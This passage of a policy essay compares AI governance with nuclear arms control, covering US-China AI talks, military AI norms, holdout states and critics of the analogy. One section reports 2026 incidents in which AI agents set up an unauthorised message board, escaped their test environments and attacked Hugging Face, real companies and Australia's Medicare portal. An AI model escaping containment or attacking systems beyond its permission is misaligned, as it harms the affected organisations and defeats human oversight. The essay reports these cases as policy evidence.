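Dodge and Hochberg's complaint that the Communist Party could help Chinese companies cheat applies most strongly to the ban on research. Once inside a Chinese data centre, inspectors could count chips without the government's goodwill, but they would need people to tell them about forbidden research. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would risk prison and have no independent court or newspaper to turn to. An American who revealed a classified project could also go to prison, but journalists and members of Congress would be more likely to take up the story.

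China's hierarchy could also slow its response in a crisis. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University expects Chinese officials to stay silent until the top leadership has decided what to say, which "may take days if not longer". Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. In other respects China is better prepared for talks. Its foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI, whereas in the United States responsibility is spread over the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies.

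It is easier to see whether the United States is keeping its promises than whether China is, but American promises may not last any longer. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the comprehensive test ban treaty fell 19 votes short. A president can make a lesser agreement without the Senate, but the next president can leave it, as happened with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask whether an American commitment would survive the next election.

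At present neither the United States nor China wants a halt. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to one, and they proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In November 2026, Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he added that superintelligence had "some bad elements" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The two statements are compatible if he meant that each country would write its own rules, but such rules would not protect either country from the other's projects.

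Some American politicians want much more. After Alexandr Wang of Meta warned on 22 November that humanity might lose control of superintelligence, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying that action could not wait until 2027. A ban in American law would make the United States a more credible partner, but unless it was conditional on a Chinese ban, it would also give up what American negotiators could offer in exchange.

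### What the two governments have agreed

Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Observers disagreed about what the dialogue should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI and put modest limits on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposed a crisis management system with red lines on issues such as cyberattacks and model theft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls both proposals too ambitious for the next stage and warns against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

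Proposals followed in September from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who belong to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gives an American and a Chinese perspective side by side, although news reports presented it as a joint plan for nuclear-style safeguards. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. An AI system might exceed its instructions, and the victim could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the attack.

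Jiang proposed that AI never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that energy, finance and healthcare be protected. He also wanted the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, since each could otherwise use the phrase for a different degree of automation. A military hotline would let one side tell the other that an AI operation was accidental or still under investigation. The Straits Times reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

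None of these measures would limit how capable AI systems become, so they would not prevent the accident that the MIRI team fears. But a state that stays out cannot spoil them. A hotline between Washington and Beijing works even if a third state refuses to join, and each side gains from being able to explain its own mistakes.

The American and Chinese governments took up the easier part of this agenda. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but he kept export controls on chips out of the talks (Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Xi's visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis*). The two sides agreed, however, to set up a channel for AI incidents and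 to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

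Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. This is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Like NPT+, it sets a norm of use, but it does not control who may have the technology. China's official news agency quoted Xi telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

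VOA found no mention of the understanding in the written statements released after the talks, so the public account of what Trump accepted comes from Bessent. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major military action, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds has taken part in the decision. Either government could break the promise in wartime without the other being able to prove it.

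Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent saying that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. Access to chips is the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in return for accepting limits on AI, but the offer will be worth less each year if China's own chips improve.

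Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems might have more potential than agreements on AI or nuclear weapons separately. It doubts that governments can rebuild the treaties of the superpower era now that there are three nuclear "peers" with disputes in several regions. Perry World House has begun a project to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington could accept. Trump and Xi have another chance to put something in writing in mid-December, when they plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

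## What else separates AI from the bomb, and what the comparison can still teach

The United States and China would give up little by keeping humans in charge of military decisions, which helps explain why Trump and Xi could agree on it in Shenzhen. They would give up far more by limiting AI itself, because their businesses, hospitals and armed forces would have to do without systems they want. Critics of the nuclear comparison count this sacrifice among several differences that they think make nuclear rules a poor model for AI. Some of these differences make a state more likely to refuse a limit, while others make its refusal less dangerous.

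### A technology with uses everywhere

In their AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that debates about it quickly become debates about weapons. AI has uses in nearly every industry. Many of its military uses, such as helping officers make decisions or predicting when a machine will need repair, have little to do with weapons. Sweden saved money by giving up its nuclear weapons programme, but a country that gave up frontier AI might forgo new medicines, cheaper software and a large export industry.

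In the earlier illustration, where winning was worth 1 and catastrophe −9, a state that was sure its rival would hold back would build only if it put the risk of catastrophe below 10 per cent. If economic benefits make a working system worth 2, catastrophe is 4.5 times as bad as success is good, and the switching point rises to 1/(4.5 + 1), or about 18 per cent. A government that put the risk at 15 per cent would have kept an agreement with a rival it trusted, but with the higher payoff it would build even if it trusted the rival completely.

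The problem is smaller if a limit still allows most useful AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, an expert on international economics, argues that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to use across its economy. If he is right, a country that accepted a limit on new models could still compete by using its existing models better. But nobody knows in advance which medicines or inventions would need a model above the limit, so governments will disagree about how much they are giving up.

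Because AI has so many uses, a coalition also has more to offer or withhold. Many countries manage without nuclear power, but a small country whose companies lost access to the leading AI services could fall behind in several industries at once. This makes trade pressure on a small holdout stronger than it was with nuclear technology, at least until that country can download an open model that is nearly as good. Such pressure would do little to the United States or China, which have their own models.

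### Where peaceful use ends

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear controls were easier to design because a clear line separates peaceful from military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. The United States has therefore been able to make agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Klyman and Piliero see no such line in AI. A system that helps chemists design a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that writes business emails can write disinformation.

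Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, thinks this account of the nuclear line is too simple. She writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where the line was, which governments settled through political, legal and technical negotiation. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and the NPT does not ban enrichment plants that bring a state close to a bomb. Klyman and Piliero themselves describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, although France uses it to make reactor fuel.

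Röhrlich adds that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. Diplomats can likewise negotiate limits on AI without waiting for scientists to discover a natural boundary between safe and dangerous systems. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI team's draft treaty is one such limit that would be set by agreement.

Nuclear negotiators had the advantage of arguing about a quantity that physics keeps stable. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent is as close to weapons grade today as it was in 1970. A ceiling on training compute is less stable, because better algorithms could let a state stay below it and still build a system the drafters meant to forbid.

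### Value that grows by degrees

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons are unusual because their value is all-or-nothing. Even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states treat its owner. Machine guns, aircraft carriers and electricity instead became more valuable to a country as its versions improved, and Horowitz and Kahn place AI with these technologies.

A nuclear test gives other governments a clear occasion to act. India's test in 1974 helped bring exporting countries together to write common rules. A model slightly better than the last one gives them no such occasion, and a holdout can exploit this by advancing in small steps. If other states think no single 20 per cent improvement is worth a crisis, a holdout that makes 12 in a row will reach almost nine times its starting level (1.2¹² ≈ 8.9).

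The same gradual progress also makes each step less frightening, because a state that is slightly behind can usually catch up. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat*, an essay from a Stanford University security research centre, compares the danger from AI to nuclear winter, the long cold that smoke from burning cities might cause, rather than to the explosions. It warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. A government that thought this way might treat every advance by a rival as its last chance to stop that rival.

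Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, a breakthrough in superintelligence that gives its owner a lasting lead. They consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. That is a reason to be cautious about forecasts, but it does not settle what a government should do if it thinks the chance is 10 per cent. If such a threshold exists, nobody knows where it is, so a holdout could cross it without other states noticing and perhaps without meaning to.

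The nuclear threshold was not always visible either. Israel has never acknowledged its bombs, and South Africa built six without a confirmed test. Other governments learned to act on earlier signs, such as an undeclared enrichment plant. For AI, a coalition could agree to respond to any unapproved large training run. Governments would then have an agreed point at which to act, which the technology itself does not provide, but they would sometimes punish a state for building a harmless model.

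### Governments and their companies

States built the first nuclear weapons and still guard them, but companies build frontier AI. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine learning models and governments produced two. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, finds the contrast absurd. He writes in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that the United States went to war to keep Iran from building a bomb but asks nothing of a company whose chief executive compares its technology with nuclear material. Outside the United States, the European Union's AI Act does put duties on developers of the largest models, but those duties are far lighter than the controls on a nuclear plant.

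In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the War on the Rocks essay mentioned at the beginning, Gibbons (2026) compares the people who make decisions about nuclear weapons and AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. But the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that criminals might later use against millions of people, answers mainly to investors. The armed forces try to keep every warhead "safe, secure, and under positive control", whereas AI companies make money by getting their models to as many customers as possible, though they have sometimes delayed or restricted a release.

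Because private companies develop AI, a government can break an agreement without intending to. Suppose the United States and China each have four companies capable of building a forbidden system, and each company has a 1 per cent chance in any year of doing so without its government's knowledge. If the companies decide independently, the chance of at least one breach in ten years is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55 per cent. If each country had a single project with the same yearly chance, the chance of a breach over the same period would be 18 per cent.

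On the other hand, a government has powers over its own companies that it does not have over a foreign state. It can send police into a data centre, cut off the electricity and prosecute the directors. Eight companies under two determined governments may be easier to restrain than one determined government. It is harder for a rival to know whether a government is telling the truth when it blames a company for a breach. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing a rule from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could not excuse a breach by saying that a company had acted alone.

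The US government has not shown that it would use its powers to hold its companies back. Gibbons recounts how Anthropic lost a Department of Defense contract because it would not drop its objections to certain uses of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and courts found the label unlawful. The government had punished a company for caution. Chinese officials might also reasonably wonder whether an American promise to restrain AI companies would survive the same courts. The Chinese government can put pressure on its companies more directly, but Americans would find it harder to tell whether it was doing so.

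Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an international arrangement modelled on the NPT in which only states with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful AI chips, according to a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* that Minval published in Russian. A country that wanted to host other people's AI projects would first have to supervise them. The United States already has most of the chips, so other states could not easily apply this condition to it.

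LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. A country can pass a domestic law without other countries' agreement, and the law would reduce the chance of an accident there. Companies would object that it gave foreign competitors the lead. How strong that objection is depends on the law, since requiring companies to test models and report accidents slows them much less than banning them from training models.

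### No Hiroshima, and the summer of 2026

No deadly AI disaster has convinced governments everywhere that the technology is dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the consensus behind nuclear rules to the destruction the bomb caused in 1945, and Klyman and Piliero hope that governments will regulate AI without needing a similar catastrophe. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 partly tested that hope.

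Gibbons reports that OpenAI's agents set up a message board without permission, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and divided into teams before they escaped their test and attacked Hugging Face in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records and, according to Daalder, found three occasions when its models had escaped a test and attacked the systems of real companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* describes another case, made public on 23 September, in which an OpenAI model hacked into the Australian government's Medicare portal.

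These incidents did far less harm than Hiroshima and had far less effect on public opinion. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”* summarises in Romanian, says that they alarmed Washington but were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage. It therefore argues that such incidents are unlikely to produce the lasting pressure needed to build and maintain oversight. Washington and Beijing have since agreed on an incident channel but not on a limit for the systems that cause the incidents, which supports the essay's argument.

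The near miss of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 may be a better nuclear parallel. According to the essay, a Soviet submarine almost fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect an American spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline the following year, five years before the NPT opened for signature. The AI incident channel resembles that hotline. But in 1962 both leaders feared that war might be days away, and nothing in the summer of 2026 put a president in that position.

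Röhrlich also questions whether the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders that they had to stop the bomb from spreading. Several founders of the nuclear system thought they could not prevent it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to set up. The attack had shown both how terrible the weapon was and how much its owner could do with it, and Stalin reacted by committing fully to a bomb of his own.

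An AI disaster could likewise encourage restraint or racing, depending on what went wrong. If developers lost control of a system and it harmed their own country, other governments would have a selfish reason to stop similar projects, but they would have a reason to hurry if an AI system quickly won a war for its owner. The incidents of 2026 were small examples of lost control, so more of them might strengthen the case for a limit, though they might also look like ordinary security faults that engineers can fix one at a time. For the near term, Gibbons advises making test environments more secure, though she adds that delaying the release of more capable models may be necessary.

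A government that doesn't share others' fear of AI may think calls for restraint are a trick. Homeland Security News Wire reports that China saw recent calls for an AI slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. A state that doubts both the danger and the motives of those who warn of it is likely to hold out, and more evidence of the danger would address only the first doubt.

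### What the critics would use instead

Horowitz and Kahn want governments to adapt existing institutions. Regulators already oversee bank loans, consumer products and weapons testing, and could do the same when AI is involved. Their international models are civil aviation, telecommunications and the law of the sea, where states coordinate the use of technologies that many of them have. These arrangements differ in how they deal with states that refuse to join, and none was designed for a state whose single project could endanger everyone.

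The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards that each country applies to its own airlines. It can't ground an aircraft, but other governments can refuse to let a poorly supervised airline land, and the European Union keeps a list of banned airlines. This works because an international airline needs foreign airports. An AI company that wanted foreign customers would be under similar pressure to pass foreign tests, but a government that built a superintelligence for its own use could ignore those tests without losing anything.

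Technical standards often need even less enforcement. The International Telecommunication Union, which Röhrlich traces back to a telegraph union founded in Paris in 1865, coordinates radio frequencies. A country that ignores the agreed frequencies both causes and suffers interference, so it usually prefers to comply. Common methods for testing models or reporting accidents might spread the same way, because each country benefits from understanding the others' results. A limit on capability is different, since a state may gain by exceeding it while everyone else stays below it.

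The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows that an agreement can survive defiance by great powers. The United States has never joined, although it follows most of the rules. China joined but rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, and it has not given them up. Ships from most countries still benefit from the rest of the convention, much as the NPT continued without India.

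Klyman and Piliero would focus on conduct, because a state can promise to limit how it uses AI without giving up the technology. They want a joint American and Chinese statement limiting the use of AI in influence operations, modelled on the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. That pledge has a mixed record, and by 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was publicly saying that China had broken it.

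Klyman and Piliero's more promising model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union kept their warships but agreed not to manoeuvre dangerously close to each other. It also required advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. They suggest similar notices for AI accidents and for the start of large training runs. As with a hotline, two states could keep the arrangement even if a third refused to join. But a rival told of a large training run might hurry to match it, so the notice would work best alongside some limit on what followed.

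They also draw on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection agency. They think a similar arrangement might be feasible for AI if governments graded laboratories by how dangerous their work was, and gave one agency the power to license them and another the power to close them. But the convention's history is evidence against doing without inspectors, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for almost two decades.

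Another suggestion is to develop safety technology that rivals would also use. American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, and Klyman and Piliero say the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former American official, who wants a "permissive action link for AI" that one would be glad for competitors to use. A state that refused every treaty might still adopt such a device to keep control of its own systems. Sharing it could be difficult, however. Hatz cites a study of nuclear safety cooperation by Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

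Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* also recommends looking beyond weapons. It treats artificial general intelligence as a new information technology and wants strategists to study how states managed or failed to manage earlier ones. This makes sense for surveillance, disinformation and hacking, where other states' restraint is still valuable when one state misbehaves. Horowitz and Kahn can accept models that tolerate a holdout because they consider superintelligence unproven. Someone who thinks a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone will find those models useful but far too weak.

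### What an imperfect comparison is good for

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison without claiming that AI and nuclear weapons are very similar. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, then followed up the reference lists of what she found. She kept 43 works, excluding those that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth and those that made no recommendations for AI. Her sample therefore leans towards scholars who thought the comparison worth pursuing, and her English-only search will have missed much of what Chinese scholars have written.

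She sorts the works by the problem they address:

- the early development of a powerful technology;
- security and strategy between rival states;
- international institutions and agreements;
- safety regulation within a country.

The last of these has had the least attention in debates about holdouts because it hardly involves them. Several of the works would require AI developers to show, before they proceed, that certain risks are below an agreed level, as nuclear operators must. Others propose compulsory accident reporting, or liability rules that make the operator pay for damage and carry insurance. A country could adopt any of these measures without other countries' agreement. Hatz finds this group of works fairly optimistic, which is understandable because a regulator can close a domestic reactor without asking a foreign government.

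Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear weapons. It gives people concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a rivalry and explaining where AI differs. Critics of MAIM, for example, use the nuclear concept productively when they show exactly where MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction.

The comparison also provides warnings. In one of the works that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas about AI would leak to close rivals even under wartime security. He therefore rejected plans to delay safety research until a project was nearly finished, because the leading project would then have very little time to do it. Some nuclear policies failed, and others succeeded but would not work for AI. Knowing why they would fail for AI saves negotiators from trying them.

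The third use of the comparison is to make bold proposals respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, statesmen seriously discussed handing the world's most dangerous technology to an international body. Hatz infers from this period that a new technology can briefly widen what governments will consider. Most of the plans from those years failed, but Churchill and Roosevelt heard the physicist Niels Bohr's appeals, which makes it harder to dismiss international control of AI as unthinkable. The opportunity may be short, so it also seems wise to have a detailed proposal ready before a crisis.

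This is a good answer to critics who reject the comparison because the technologies differ, but a weaker one to those who think the comparison does harm. Horowitz and Kahn worry that it raises false hopes of keeping AI from spreading and takes time away from more practical work. The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that it makes the nuclear system look better than it was, since that system often depended on pressure from the superpowers and on luck. Politicians who speak of a new Manhattan Project use the comparison less carefully than the scholars in Hatz's sample. Hatz replies that policymakers already use it, so scholars do more good by correcting it than by ignoring it. That seems right, provided they also correct the habit of treating every refusal to cooperate as fatal, which the nuclear record does not support.

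The table shows how the four differences affect the problem of a holdout.

| Difference from nuclear weapons | How it makes a holdout harder to deal with | What works in the coalition's favour |
|---|---|---|
| AI is useful across the economy | Restraint costs more, so more states are tempted to refuse | Access to AI services is a valuable reward for small states |
| Its military value grows by degrees | No test marks the moment to respond, and small advances add up | A small lead is tolerable, and there may be time to catch up |
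| Private companies build it | A government may break its promise because it cannot control its companies, or may blame them for a breach it ordered | Governments can close, search and prosecute companies on their own territory |
| No disaster has produced a shared fear | States disagree about the risk and suspect one another's motives | Governments can still agree on testing and incident reports, and accidents may bring their views closer |
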